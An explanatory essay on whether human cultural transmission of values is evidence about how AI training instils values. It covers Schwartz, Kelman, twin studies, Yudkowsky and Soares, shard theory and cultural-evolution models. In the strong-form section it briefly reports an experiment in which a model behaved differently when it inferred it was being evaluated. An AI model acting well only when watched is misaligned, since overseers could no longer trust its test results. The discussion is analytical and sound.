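# Limits of cultural value transmission as evidence about training AI values

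## What it means for a culture, or a training run, to pass on values

Cultural transmission of values is the process by which people come to want, admire and condemn roughly the same things as the people around them. Parents, schools, churches and governments all try to steer it, with mixed results. Those results interest writers on artificial intelligence because large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, learn mostly from text that people wrote and that reflects their values. Some of these writers treat this human record as grounds for doubt that a model trained on such text will come to hold human values, while others treat it as grounds for confidence.

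The Marxist states of the twentieth century wanted citizens who would put the common good before their own (the New Soviet Man, in the Soviet version). The psychologist Steven Pinker (2004), in *Why nature & nurture won’t go away*, judges that these states often did change how people behaved, but only through massive coercion, partly because they had misjudged how easily human motives would change with new circumstances. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reports nearly the opposite experience with training that starts from text prediction. In a post on its *persona selection model*, the company writes that human-like behaviour appears to be the default in AI assistants, and that it would not know how to train one that was not human-like. Both accounts describe only behaviour, so they leave open whether the citizens or the model held any new values. The phrase "passing on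 values" is too vague to settle that question.

### Values and value priorities

A value here means a lasting standard of what is worth wanting or doing that guides choices across situations. Rules are narrower. Honesty applies in business, in sport and among friends, whereas a rule against copying in exams applies only in exams. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022) adds in *Understanding values* that values are tied to feelings and that people rank them. How highly a person ranks one value relative to others is a value priority, and it shows in trade-offs. In an example from Schwartz's *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, going to church serves tradition, conformity, security and benevolence but conflicts somewhat with hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. Two people who hold all seven values can therefore make different choices about going to church because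 they rank those values differently.

Those names come from a list of ten basic values, which Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, tells apart by the goal behind each.

| Value | What a person who ranks it high wants |
|---|---|
| Self-direction | To think and act independently, to choose, create and explore |
| Stimulation | Novelty, excitement, challenge |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself |
| Achievement | Personal success by the standards of one's society |
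| Power | Status, and control over people and resources |
| Security | Safety and stability for oneself, one's relationships and society |
| Conformity | To hold back impulses that would upset others or break social rules |
| Tradition | To respect and keep the customs of one's culture or religion |
| Benevolence | The welfare of the people one deals with regularly |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people, and of nature |

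Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle. Neighbouring values are easy to pursue together, and opposite values conflict. Power and achievement sit opposite benevolence and universalism, while self-direction and stimulation sit opposite security, conformity and tradition. Samples from 67 nations fit this pattern. Researchers in 18 countries added items they thought the questionnaire lacked, but found no eleventh value. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* later divided the same circle into 19 values, though ten are easier to work with.

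If people everywhere recognise all ten of Schwartz's values, a state that wants selfless citizens hardly needs to introduce anyone to benevolence. It has to get people to rank benevolence and universalism above power, achievement and hedonism. In his survey proposal, Schwartz argues that inborn needs and temperaments limit which priorities a society can transmit, so parents and teachers have to tolerate a fair amount of hedonism and stimulation, even when it is disruptive. His argument is about human nature, and it doesn't establish where the limits lie.

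Researchers mostly measure people's priorities by asking them. In *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath (2016) gave German twins aged 7 to 11, and their parents, 30 short portraits of a person, such as someone who likes taking risks or wants to be in charge. Each respondent rated from 1 to 6 how much like them that person was. The researchers then subtracted each respondent's average rating from their scores, which removes any general habit of agreeing but keeps the ranking. Power ranked last among both children and parents. However, a child who has worked out which portraits adults approve of can rate those highly, whatever the child's own priorities are.

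### Knowing a value, complying with it, holding it

A learner who is taught a value may merely know it, so that she can explain what it requires and predict what someone who held it would do. She may comply outwardly, behaving as the value requires while someone watches or rewards her. Or she may internalise it, holding it as her own and continuing to act on it when the pressure and the watching end. Knowledge is the easiest of the three to teach, because it doesn't require the learner to accept the value. An anthropologist can know a creed thoroughly without believing it, and a swindler has to know what his victims take for honesty.

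In *Compliance, identification, and internalization*, the social psychologist Herbert Kelman (1958) gave the standard account of how compliance differs from internalisation. He placed a third process, identification, between them, in which a person takes on a belief because it belongs to a relationship or role she wants. In *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, Kelman (2006) recalls that religious conversion and "brainwashing" were among the cases that led him to the idea. Converts really change their beliefs, but the new beliefs still depend on outside support.

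His first experiment, from 1953, should worry anyone planning a programme of moral education. Seventh-grade pupils heard a talk about comic books that went against their own views, then wrote essays about it. Some had strong encouragement to side with the speaker and an attractive, guaranteed reward for doing so. Others had much more freedom. The pupils under pressure conformed more in their essays, but questionnaires before and after showed that the freer pupils had changed their minds more.

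The 1958 experiment tested each process separately. Black first-year college students listened to one of four taped interviews about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling on school segregation. One speaker seemed to control resources the students needed, another seemed attractive, a third seemed credible, and a fourth, included for comparison, seemed none of these. The students then filled in three questionnaires. They knew the speaker would see their answers to the first. He would not see the second, but he was still fresh in their minds when they answered it. By the third, he was no longer fresh in their minds and would not see their answers. Students who heard the powerful speaker showed a change of attitude only when he would see their answers, while those who heard the attractive speaker showed one only when he was fresh in their minds. Students who heard the credible speaker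 showed a change on all three questionnaires.

An opinion about a court ruling, measured minutes after a tape, is much smaller than a value, but the same logic applies to testing both. A researcher can find out whether people know a value by asking what it requires in a case they have not met before. Removing the observer and the reward separates compliance from the rest. Testing for identification also requires removing the group or the admired person, and then waiting. Internalised conduct should survive all of that and spread to new issues. In a 1960 experiment, Kelman tied a proposal for science teaching either to groups that the listeners liked or to the value of personal responsibility. The attitudes based on the value were more flexible and extended more readily to other questions. He also warns that an internalised value can lose out to a competing one on a given day, so a single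 lapse is weak evidence that the value was not internalised.

### Differences between people, and what they have in common

Much of the evidence on upbringing comes from twin studies, which report heritability, the share of the variation in a trait within one population that is associated with genetic differences. MedlinePlus, the US government's health information site, explains that a heritability of 0.7 means that 70% of the variation in that population is due to genetic differences, not that genes cause 70% of the trait. In *The Heritability of Language*, the linguist Karin Stromswold gives the example of fingers. Genes give people ten fingers, but because nearly everyone has ten, genetic differences explain none of the normal variation, and the heritability is zero.

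Native language is the reverse case, a trait that is wholly learned even though genes explain much of how people differ in it. Tosto, Hayiou-Thomas and colleagues (2017), in *The Genetic Architecture of Oral Language, Reading Fluency, and Reading Comprehension*, followed roughly 7,000 pairs of British twins from homes where English was the only language. The heritability of spoken language skill, meaning the share of variation that genetic differences account for, rose from 0.27 at age 7 to 0.47 at 12 and 0.55 at 16. For reading fluency it was 0.73 at 7 and 0.64 at 16. But genetic differences don't explain why the twins speak English. As Pinker points out, children learn whatever language surrounds them, equally fast whatever their ancestry. If the same twins had been raised in Osaka, they would have grown up speaking Japanese, and a twin study there might have found similar heritabilities.

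Culture can also move a whole population's average while heritability stays high. Standard estimates of the heritability of IQ run from 0.5 to 0.8, although *Genes, culture, and scientific racism* reports 0.29 to 0.42 from models in which parents pass on culture as well as genes. Average IQ in the United States rose by 18 points between 1947 and 2002, and genetic change cannot explain that rise.

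Values seem to mix the two patterns. Pinker writes that the particular religion a person practises is not heritable at all, but that her degree of religiosity partly is. A twin study of value priorities can address only the second kind of fact. Kandler and colleagues recruited their families in two German states, so comparing the children with each other can't reveal any influence that a German childhood had on all of them equally. A finding that parents have little effect on how children differ would therefore be compatible with culture having an enormous effect on all of them. Nor would a value shared by the whole sample have to come from culture. Everyone in it may rank power last because German culture taught them to, or because of biology that humans share.

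### Three forms of the pretraining claim

A training run for a language model has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in a vast body of mostly human text, such as news articles and forum threads. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant by using examples, ratings or rewards to make the answers they prefer more likely. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining already teaches a model a good deal about people. For example, if a story has Linda asking David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, the model has to keep track of what each of them wants and believes to continue the story well. On their account, pretraining produces a repertoire of characters, and post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant.

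The pretraining claim is that learning from human text gives a model human values. This claim can mean very different things, and evidence about how human cultures pass on values is far more relevant to some of those meanings than to others.

The weak form of the claim is that the model can represent human values, which corresponds to knowing a value. There is little reason to doubt this. The story of Linda and David already requires some of this ability, and *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026), which studies how to elicit moral judgements from models without human labels, cites growing evidence that pretrained models have much of their competence before post-training begins. Studies of human learners add almost nothing here, because it is already known that people can understand values they reject, and researchers can test the model directly.

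The middle form is that the model acts on human values by default, without special effort by its developers. Anthropic's remark about human-like behaviour leans towards this view. Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) partly agree in *From Model Training to Model Raising*. They argue that a model absorbs whatever values the raw text contains, but ends up as a mixture of personas with no commitment to any core set. A more sceptical view is that pretraining teaches facts and associations rather than values. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes this as the common understanding and then questions it.

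There is some direct evidence that pretraining gives models value leanings as well as facts. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten reward models, which score answers during post-training. Those built on Meta's Llama favoured "agency" (roughly, competence and getting ahead), while those built on Google's Gemma favoured "communion" (warmth and ties to others). The difference remained when the preference data and fine-tuning were identical, and the researchers traced it to the pretrained models, so a leaning from pretraining can survive later training. Yet Llama and Gemma both learned from human text and still leaned in different directions, which counts against the expectation that human text yields one set of human values. It is also not obvious that anyone wants a model to have the full set, since Schwartz's list of values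 includes power over other people.

The human evidence relevant to the middle form is about ordinary exposure. It covers whether children take on the priorities of their parents or their peers, and which values differ or recur between societies. Averages matter more here than heritabilities, because the question is what any learner would absorb from the same material. All of this evidence is harder to apply to models because children have inborn needs that may help or hinder a value in taking hold, whereas a model encounters such needs only in what people have written about them.

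Under the strong form of the claim, the model holds human values robustly as it grows more capable. It must therefore internalise those values, since a model could behave well only when observed. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on documents stating that it adds type hints (notes in computer code about the kind of data to expect) only during evaluations. The model then added them when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated. This habit is harmless, but a model that behaved well only during evaluations would pass every test it recognised. Marks and colleagues also leave open whether something other than the Assistant character might drive a model's behaviour, and how that could change in future systems. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *the persona selection model* expanded on this concern with a scenario in which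 training by reward outgrows pretraining and distorts the character that pretraining supplied.

The relevant human cases for the strong form are those where heavy pressure to adopt a value was later removed: pupils after the regime that taught them fell, prisoners after release, and people who left a cult. These cases can show whether people keep a value once nobody is enforcing it. But the strong form is a claim about learners who become far more capable than their teachers, which none of these people did.

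## Arguments that use human upbringing as evidence about AI

Some developers and researchers defend the comparison between training an AI and raising a child. In its constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants the model to think and behave, Anthropic suggests that its relationship to Claude "has analogies to parents raising a child" (quoted in *The AI welfare movement's uncertainty principle*). Aydin and colleagues go further and propose rewriting the pretraining text as the experiences of a single "I". For example, the model would read about a kind grandfather who explains sustainable forestry and passes on a sense of care, instead of a dry encyclopedia entry on forestry. Training would progress from simple definitions of honesty to hard dilemmas in journalism or medicine.

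Aydin and colleagues point out that children can become decent people without being told the rules, and they hope a model could absorb values from its text in the same way. They are wary of comparisons with people but note that humans are the only available example of aligning an organism with general intelligence. Critics think the comparison overstates how much older relatives shape a child's values and understates the child's own contribution.

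### The detached lever

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, attacked the idea of raising an AI like a child. He called the mistake the detached lever fallacy, after a television plot he had heard about. The heroes capture an alien ship that can dematerialise. Their captain pries off the control lever and takes it back to his own ship, which can then dematerialise too. In reality, the lever would do nothing, because the machinery it controls is still on the alien ship.

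For Yudkowsky, good parenting is a lever of this kind. People notice parenting because it varies from family to family, and they overlook the machinery inside the child because every child has it. He supports this with a point from evolutionary biology. An animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather needs more genetic machinery than one that always has a thick coat, since it must also sense the cold and connect that sense to its fur. Someone who sees only the cold and the coat may think that the cold did all the work. Applied to upbringing, the argument runs as follows:

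1. Kind but occasionally strict parents can bring up kind children because natural selection gave children machinery that responds to such parents in that way.
2. A response that depends on upbringing needs more built-in structure than one that appears regardless.
3. An AI has no such structure unless its designers put it there.
4. So a kind upbringing will not make an AI kind, and designers would find it easier to build in kindness directly than to build in the right response to kind parents.

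Only the claim about children depends on facts about humans. Yudkowsky's best evidence for it is creole languages. Children who grow up hearing a makeshift mixture of languages without a proper grammar end up speaking a language that has one, so they can't simply be copying what they hear. He also mentions that many abused children grow up to be good parents, although abuse makes them more likely to abuse their own children. His last example is that a fish can't be raised as a Mormon, which he offers against the view that culture is simply absorbed.

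The fish example shows that a learner needs the right structure, but not that the structure has to be specific to kindness or religion. A fish can't learn algebra either, and natural selection is very unlikely to have given humans a mechanism specific to algebra. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post made a similar point with arithmetic. An organism that could multiply 7 by 8 and 432 by 8,902, but not 6 by 13, would probably need more genetic instructions than one that could do all three. A general ability can produce many specific responses that neither evolution nor an engineer built one at a time.

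Yudkowsky's claim about designers has held up less well than his claim about children. He asked whether programmers were really going to write, line by line, the code that makes an AI resent its low status. Language models instead get their responses from training, much of it on text in which people repay kindness and resent slights, so a model might learn to respond in these ways without any designer intending it. When the economist Robin Hanson asked whether a grown AI would at least depend on the environment that raised it, Yudkowsky agreed, but added that *how* it depended on the environment would be up to its programmers. That is still true if "programming" includes the choice of training method, but it no longer implies that the human responses will be missing.

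### The New Soviet Man

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, along with an online supplement. One page of the supplement, *Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, restates the case against upbringing for the age of language models and gives it a historical example:

1. The Soviet state tried to create a New Soviet Man who would be perfectly selfless and altruistic, and it failed.
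2. It failed because human psychology is less malleable than the Soviets thought, and much of human nature reasserts itself even under a great re-education programme.
3. So what a learner becomes depends on the drives it already has as well as on what others teach it.
4. An AI has a radically different architecture and origin, and lacks the human drives.
5. So an AI would not respond to a Soviet training programme, or to a kindergarten, as a human would, and it will end up with different values.

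The human evidence here is a state's failure to make people selfless and, above all, the explanation for that failure. A state could fail at this because its teachers didn't believe the lesson, because daily life rewarded people who looked after themselves, or because posters and lectures are a poor way to teach any value. None of those explanations requires a fixed human nature. The size of the failure also matters. Perfect selflessness is an extreme target, and a country could miss it while still changing its citizens' value priorities a great deal.

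Yudkowsky and Soares argue that human drives resisted the Soviet programme to mould citizens. Even if they are right, it is unclear what follows for AI. A learner without those drives lacks that source of resistance, so one could just as easily conclude that an AI would be *easier* to mould than a Russian. They answer that AIs are not blank slates (minds with no inborn content) either. They think training leaves an AI with strange drives of its own, and they cite the way ChatGPT seems to lead mentally unwell users deeper into psychosis. But this is evidence about AI, and its strength does not depend on the Soviet example. That example mainly counts against the assumption that teaching alone determines what a learner becomes.

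In a footnote to the same page, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that language models learn to imitate people, but point out that an AI that imitates a drunk person does not become drunk. This is a good objection to inferring values from a few pleasant conversations. It is weaker against a model that imitates a kind person in every situation, including when it has no reason to think anyone is checking, because a value is just something that guides choices across situations. Being drunk requires alcohol in the blood, but it isn't clear what comparable thing such a model would lack that it needs to be kind.

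### Kindness as an accident

In *Human Values Are Contingent*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a candidate for the missing ingredient. They guess that our ancestors needed to predict one another, to work out who was a friend and who was about to betray them. Brains are hard to predict, but early humans had similar brains, so a person could predict a neighbour by using her own brain to pretend to be him. They think she then began to feel some of what she imagined him feeling, which would explain why people wince when they see someone drop a rock on his toe.

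Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training, can't take this shortcut. A new model has no human-like brain to reuse and no human body, so it has to learn about people as things unlike itself. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the real history of empathy is probably more complicated, but they think empathy arose from some accident of this kind, which AI is unlikely to repeat.

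The researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that empathy did not have to evolve for its social benefits, and that it follows naturally from the way brains learn what is rewarding. *Against empathy-by-default* objects mainly that brains can easily attach different feelings to similar things, such as tofu and feta, so another person's pain may resemble mine without bothering me at all. If Millidge is right, learners with quite different origins might also develop empathy, whereas the objection implies that something extra has to make other people's pain matter to them.

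Yudkowsky and Soares also give culture a large role. They credit Christian universalism, the belief that God made all people and gave them equal standing, with helping to mostly end slavery, and they doubt that humanity would have done so regardless of the path its culture took. Yet they deny that this supports raising an AI like a child. They argue that culture had those effects by acting on human brains, and that another species would have reacted differently to each event, with the differences compounding over time.

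This gives culture much more power than the Soviet example suggests, where culture "doesn't matter enough". Both claims can be true if culture changes some values much more easily than others. Perhaps a culture can get people to accept more of the people around them as equals, but can't get anyone to care about strangers as much as about their own children. History and fieldwork can help establish which values culture can change.

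### What human text adds

The obvious reply to these arguments is that a language model, unlike a fish or an alien, is trained on an enormous amount of human writing. In *If AIs are trained on human data*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that this training makes human-like concepts more salient in an AI's thinking, and so makes the AI more likely to care about them, but they don't think it helps much. They compare it to asking a million monkeys at typewriters for only the first act of *Hamlet*, instead of the works of Shakespeare, and correcting their typing errors. The monkeys' chances would improve astronomically, but they would still be extremely unlikely to succeed.

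Yudkowsky and Soares think a model learns facts about words such as "love" and "kindness" because those facts help it predict text. What it steers towards depends on where many internal forces settle, and could still be strange once the model is much smarter and in circumstances unlike its training. Some drives loosely related to human concepts might survive, but caring about people in slightly the wrong way could still end badly for them. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore regard the right kind of caring as a narrow target.

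The *Hamlet* comparison illustrates how bad the odds could be, but it gives no reason to think they are that bad. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a critique of one of the central arguments in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is less sure than they are that current training methods will produce alien motives. He points out that pretraining gives a model human-like representations that its preferences could form around. Natural selection, by contrast, favoured creatures that passed on their genes but couldn't teach them to want genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it. Having human-like representations makes human-like preferences easier to reach but doesn't guarantee them, and experiments on models are needed to find out how much easier.

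### Shard theory

In 2022, Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science, and Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley, drew a more hopeful lesson from human development. They argued that people are the only general intelligences known to develop values compatible with human ones, and that because new people do this all the time, some mechanism must produce those values. They thought alignment researchers should try to find that mechanism before speculating about idealised machines that nobody had built.

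Their own account, shard theory, uses the word "value" for any influence on decisions that certain situations bring out, so even a liking for doughnuts counts. It rests on three assumptions about the brain. The first is that the genome sets the brain's large-scale plan but leaves the fine wiring of the cortex more or less random. The second is that the brain builds a model of the world by constantly predicting what it will experience next. The third is that the brain also learns from reward, through simple inborn circuits that strengthen the thoughts and actions that led to something good.

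Pope and Turner illustrate the theory with a baby and a pouch of apple juice. Suppose her genes have given her a circuit that produces a reward when she tastes sugar while hungry. She happens to sip from the pouch, and the reward makes her more likely to grab the next one she sees. Once she has a rough picture of the room, she can learn to turn round for a pouch behind her, and later to make longer plans. These learned influences make up her juice "shard". It pushes her towards juice rather than the reward signal itself, because she was thinking about juice when the reward came. Pope and Turner use this to explain why few people would want a wire in their brain's pleasure centre. Someone who cares about juice, or about her friends, can foresee that she would have less of them afterwards.

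The theory also predicts that a value will be strongest in situations like those in which it formed. Most people would ruin an expensive pair of shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, but few give the same sum to save a child far away. Pope and Turner suggest that people mostly learn to care about children face to face, perhaps because an inborn circuit responds to smiles, which would explain why a distant child moves them less.

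As an argument about AI, shard theory comes to this:

1. People learn their values within a lifetime, from prediction and from crude inborn rewards, instead of inheriting them in finished form.
2. This process regularly produces people who care about others.
3. AI systems can also learn from prediction and reward.
4. So people are the best evidence on how learned values form, and developers who understood the process could use it to give an AI the values they want.

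The argument depends on its claim about how people come to care about others, since nobody doubts that many do. Pope and Turner defend this claim by asking how genes could make someone afraid of death. The concept of death is learned, and it probably doesn't form at the same place in every brain. Genes therefore have no fixed location to connect to fear in advance, and must work through a cruder mechanism.

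That argument makes a fully hardwired fear of death unlikely, but it doesn't show that sugar, smiles and the like are enough to produce a conscience. Pope and Turner call the juice story speculative. They also leave out imitation and what they call cultural osmosis, two of the main ways societies pass on values. When a reader asked how shard theory would explain romantic jealousy, the reply was "I don't know," followed by a few guesses.

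Shard theory also gives the pretraining claim only limited support. In Pope and Turner's account, people build a model of the world through prediction and acquire values through reward. If a language model worked the same way, it would learn what people value by predicting human text, but it would get any values of its own mostly from the rewards in post-training.

Critics also worried that human decency might depend on conditions an AI won't share. People have roughly similar amounts of power and need one another's cooperation, and they treat animals, which have little power, much worse than they treat each other. Defenders of shard theory answered that loving parents and vegans do care about the powerless. They also noted that although no bird can lift a ton, the aerodynamic principles behind bird flight work for aircraft that can. They argued that until someone knows *why* some people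 care about animals, nobody can say whether the same process would work in a machine. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't show that the process would work.

### Is shard theory a blank slate?

In October 2022 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller, in *The heritability of human values*, objected that Pope and Turner had the human facts wrong. He did not think this was necessarily fatal to their project, and he agreed that AI researchers need a good theory of human values. But he thought shard theory left too little for evolution and genes to do:

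1. Twin, adoption and genomic studies show that political, religious and moral values are moderately heritable, and that the home children share explains little of how their values differ.
2. The heritability of many traits rises as people grow up.
3. If genes supplied only a few crude rewards, the same in everyone, and experience did the rest, neither of these things would be true.
4. So shard theory is too close to a blank slate, and is a poor guide to the values that AI should share.

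The first two claims are about humans, and Pope largely accepted them. In the discussion under Miller's essay, he wrote that he had expected genes to explain about 50% of the variation in a given trait, including values. But he rejected the essay's account of what shard theory predicts. He argued that inborn rewards can differ between people. He pointed out that selective breeding has made foxes tame, which suggests that foxes differed in their inborn rewards to begin with. Genes also continue to matter after birth, because the reward system operates throughout life. An artificial agent that learns from reward starts out acting at random, and its behaviour reflects its reward function more and more as training continues. Similarly, one would expect heritability to rise with age. Pope said that shard theory is a claim about the *mechanism* by which genes influence values, and that it implies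 no particular figure for heritability.

Finding a figure of about one half can't settle the dispute if both sides expect it. Miller's better argument concerned the word "learned". Evolved traits can depend on regular features of the environment to develop. Lungs need oxygen to grow properly, but it would be odd to say that they learn their structure from the air. Similarly, a child might need ordinary family life to develop a conscience, even if evolution had shaped that conscience in some detail. Pope and Miller could then agree that experience is necessary and still disagree about how much of the result was there in outline from the start. The two views are hard to tell apart because almost every child grows up among faces, smiles and people who help or hurt them.

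A commenter writing as tailcalled pointed out that twin studies nearly always stay within one culture, so they don't measure the effects of influences that everyone in that culture shares. Kandler and colleagues' German study is one example. Miller had described the shared family environment more broadly, as everything children experience by growing up in the same household and culture. A small effect of the shared home in these studies therefore doesn't show how a child's values would differ if she grew up in another century.

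This omission is serious for AI because a developer who chooses all of a model's training data controls something closer to a whole culture than to a single household. Miller's figures on the home would therefore be weak evidence about the developer's influence, even if models and children learned in exactly the same way.

### What has to be true of people

The four arguments depend on claims about people that historians, anthropologists and psychologists can test:

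- Even a state that controls schools and newspapers can't make its citizens much less selfish. The New Soviet Man argument needs this to be true. It would be in trouble if many citizens had kept the new priorities after the state stopped enforcing them.
- Within one society, the home a child grows up in has little lasting effect on how her values differ from other people's. Miller relies on this.
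- A whole culture can shift everyone's values even where individual homes make little difference. This is the possibility that tailcalled raised, and Yudkowsky and Soares's account of slavery assumes something like it.
- Some priorities, such as putting one's own family first, return whatever a society teaches. If they return in some places and not in others, human nature can't be the whole explanation.
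- Where people resist new values, inborn drives are the reason. Poor teaching, or a daily life that rewards the opposite of the lesson, could produce the same failure.
- Crude inborn rewards and ordinary experience are enough to make people care about one another. Shard theory depends on this, while the detached lever argument is much stronger if kindness needs machinery of its own.

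## Models of how cultural traits spread and change

How values pass from one generation to the next determines whether a government can permanently make people less selfish, and whether some priorities return whatever a society teaches. Researchers who study this treat a value, a word or a folktale as a cultural trait, meaning something people acquire from one another, and they track the share of a population that has it. In the selection account, people copy traits from parents, majorities and prestigious people, and more people copy some traits than others. In the attraction account, which the French anthropologist Dan Sperber proposed, learners rebuild what they see and hear, and their versions drift towards forms that human minds find easy or appealing.

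### How a value can fade while most parents succeed

Let *p* be the share of a generation that holds some value. Among the holders' children, a fraction *a* drop it. Among everyone else's children, a fraction *b* take it up. The share in the next generation, *p′*, is then

*p′* = (1 − *a*)*p* + *b*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the share of children who keep their parents' value, and the second is the share who pick it up elsewhere. The total share, *p*, stops changing when losses, *ap*, equal gains, *b*(1 − *p*), which happens at *p* = *b*/(*a* + *b*).

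Suppose a campaign has persuaded every adult to hold a value, and that from then on 20% of holders' children don't keep it (*a* = 0.20) and 5% of non-holders' children acquire it (*b* = 0.05). After three generations, only about 54% of people hold the value, and the share keeps falling towards 0.05/0.25, or 20%.

| Generation | *a* stays at 0.20 | *a* is 0.10 for one generation, then 0.20 | *a* is 0.10 for good |
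|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 65% | 73% | 82% |
| 3 | 54% | 59% | 74% |
| Long run | 20% | 20% | 33% |

More intensive teaching in the first generation delays the decline, but the share of people who hold the value still falls to 20%. A second campaign that won everybody back would only restart the decline from 100%. At these rates, the share would also rise to 20% in a population where nobody held the value at first. Teaching changes the long-run share only if it permanently changes *a* or *b*, and a majority will keep the value only if *b* is larger than *a*. A closed group can keep *a* low, but perhaps only while its members stay in the group.

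No single pair of rates fits all values. In *Culture*, Giavazzi, Petkov and Schiantarelli (2014) compared generations of European immigrants to the United States. Deep personal religious values, political orientation and some family and moral values moved very slowly towards the American norm. Attitudes to cooperation, effort, redistribution and premarital sex moved rather quickly, as did the frequency of religious practice.

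### Copying parents, majorities and the prestigious

The selection account began with two Stanford geneticists, Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman. They developed mathematical models of culture in response to public claims that genes determine intelligence, and published the first in 1973, according to *Half a century of quantitative cultural evolution* (Fogarty, Kandler and colleagues, 2024). In their 1981 book, *Cultural Transmission and Evolution*, they distinguished between vertical (from parents), horizontal (from peers) and oblique (from other elders) transmission. A single teacher or celebrity whom many young people follow can change a culture fast, while a community that agrees on its religion or politics tends to produce uniform and lasting traditions.

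The economists Bisin and Verdier (2008), in *Cultural Transmission*, set out a basic version of the theory. Each child first meets the trait of a single parent and adopts it with some probability, which is *d* for parents who hold the value and *e* for those who don't. A child who doesn't adopt the parent's trait copies a random member of the population. Losses and gains now depend on how common the value already is, and from one generation to the next its share changes by

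(*d* − *e*)*p*(1 − *p*)

If holders succeed with 60% of their children and other parents with 50%, a value that half the population holds gains 2.5 percentage points in a generation and keeps spreading until everyone holds it. If the two kinds of parent are equally effective, the share stays where it started. The model therefore has no natural level to which a value returns.

In the 1980s, the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the human ecologist Peter Richerson added psychology to these models by proposing that learners favour some sources over others. One such bias is conformity, in which learners adopt the most common trait at a rate even higher than its share of the population. *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) gives a small numerical model with a similar effect, in which each trait slightly suppresses its rival. If 60% of people start with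 a trait, its share rises to 62% after one step and 65% after two, and its rival disappears by the ninth. The same trait disappears if only 40% start with it.

Conformity can therefore make the effects of a temporary campaign permanent. A government that raised the share of people who hold a value from 40% to 60% could then end its campaign, because the new majority would keep children from dropping the value.

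Prestige bias is a preference for copying people to whom others freely defer. *Acculturation and market integration are associated with greater trust*, a study of Maasai herders in Tanzania, explains that this can be useful because judging everyone's skill directly takes time and invites mistakes, whereas other people's deference sums up many earlier observations. Experiments support both prestige bias and conformist bias, with limits. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review of this work, reports that some participants don't conform at all, and that people conform less than would earn them the most. They copy prestigious people only when prestige is a reliable sign of success and they can't see the success for themselves. They also prefer to copy people whose prestige comes from the skill in question, so a state can't assume that a famous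 athlete will be a persuasive teacher of ethics.

### Rebuilding what one hears

Claidière and colleagues argue that copying alone can't explain how people learn even a single word. A child can imitate the sound of "dog", but she has to infer its meaning because nobody can show it to her. If someone says "nice dog" about a terrier, she has to work out that the word also covers poodles but not cats. Learning a value is more like learning a word's meaning than its sound. A girl who sees her father hand back extra change can copy the act, but she has to infer whether he cares about honesty, likes the shopkeeper or is afraid of getting caught.

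Learners can keep a trait stable by rebuilding it, even when they copy badly. A student taking notes corrects a lecturer's spelling mistake, so the mistake is not passed on. Children settle on much the same central shade of red whatever samples they see, because human colour vision makes that shade stand out. Crimson and indigo stand out less, and people's ideas of those colours vary more. Sperber calls the forms that learners converge on "attractors".

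The two accounts explain a folktale's standard form differently. On the selection account, tellers copy the most memorable version they have heard. On the attraction account, each teller builds a new version from what she remembers, and the versions are similar because human memories work alike. *What are cultural attractors?* describes a consensus that people do both. The dispute is mostly about how much each process matters.

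Whether a change in values lasts may depend on whether a steady pull toward one variant is stronger than conformity to the majority. Claidière and colleagues imagine a community that has borrowed the word "data" from Latin. People who hear "dar-ta" often end up saying "day-ta", which fits English sounds better, but the reverse rarely happens. In their simulation, "day-ta" starts with 0.1% of utterances and settles at 86%. The rates of switching in each direction determine the final mix, as *a* and *b* do in the transmission equation, regardless of which form began with the majority. A value facing a steady pull away from it should therefore decline after a campaign, however many people had adopted it. If conformity is the stronger force, the value should survive only where it had won a majority.

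*Cultural Attractors* (Claidière and Sperber, 2024) includes people's surroundings among the causes of a steady pull, so the pull needn't come from human nature. Builders worldwide make dry stone walls in similar ways partly because of gravity and the shapes of stones. Customs can also support each other, as shamanism and the use of hallucinogenic plants do. Everyday Soviet life could likewise have pulled citizens back towards self-interest.

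### Fear of snakes but not of flowers

It is hard to test in people whether minds are built to learn some things more easily than others, because adults already have experience of things like snakes and flowers. Cook and Mineka (1989), in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, avoided this problem by using 22 laboratory-reared monkeys for whom both were new. They filmed other monkeys reacting with terror to a live snake and a very large toy snake, then edited the film to make two versions. One group of viewers saw the monkeys appear to react to a smaller toy snake, and the other saw the same behaviour as an apparent reaction to silk flowers.

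Before and after 12 viewing sessions, the researchers put toy snakes or flowers in an open box and timed how long each monkey took to reach over them for food. They also counted signs of fear, such as grimacing and clutching the cage. At first both groups reached quickly. Afterwards the snake group hesitated and showed fear, while the flower group reached about as quickly as before. In a second experiment, monkeys learned to fear a toy crocodile but not a toy rabbit.

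In earlier work by Cook and Mineka, monkeys had learned to treat the flowers as a cue for reward about as fast as they learned to treat toy snakes that way, so the flowers weren't simply hard to learn about. The monkeys failed to learn the link between flowers and fear. Psychologists use the term "preparedness" for this readiness to learn one link more easily than another.

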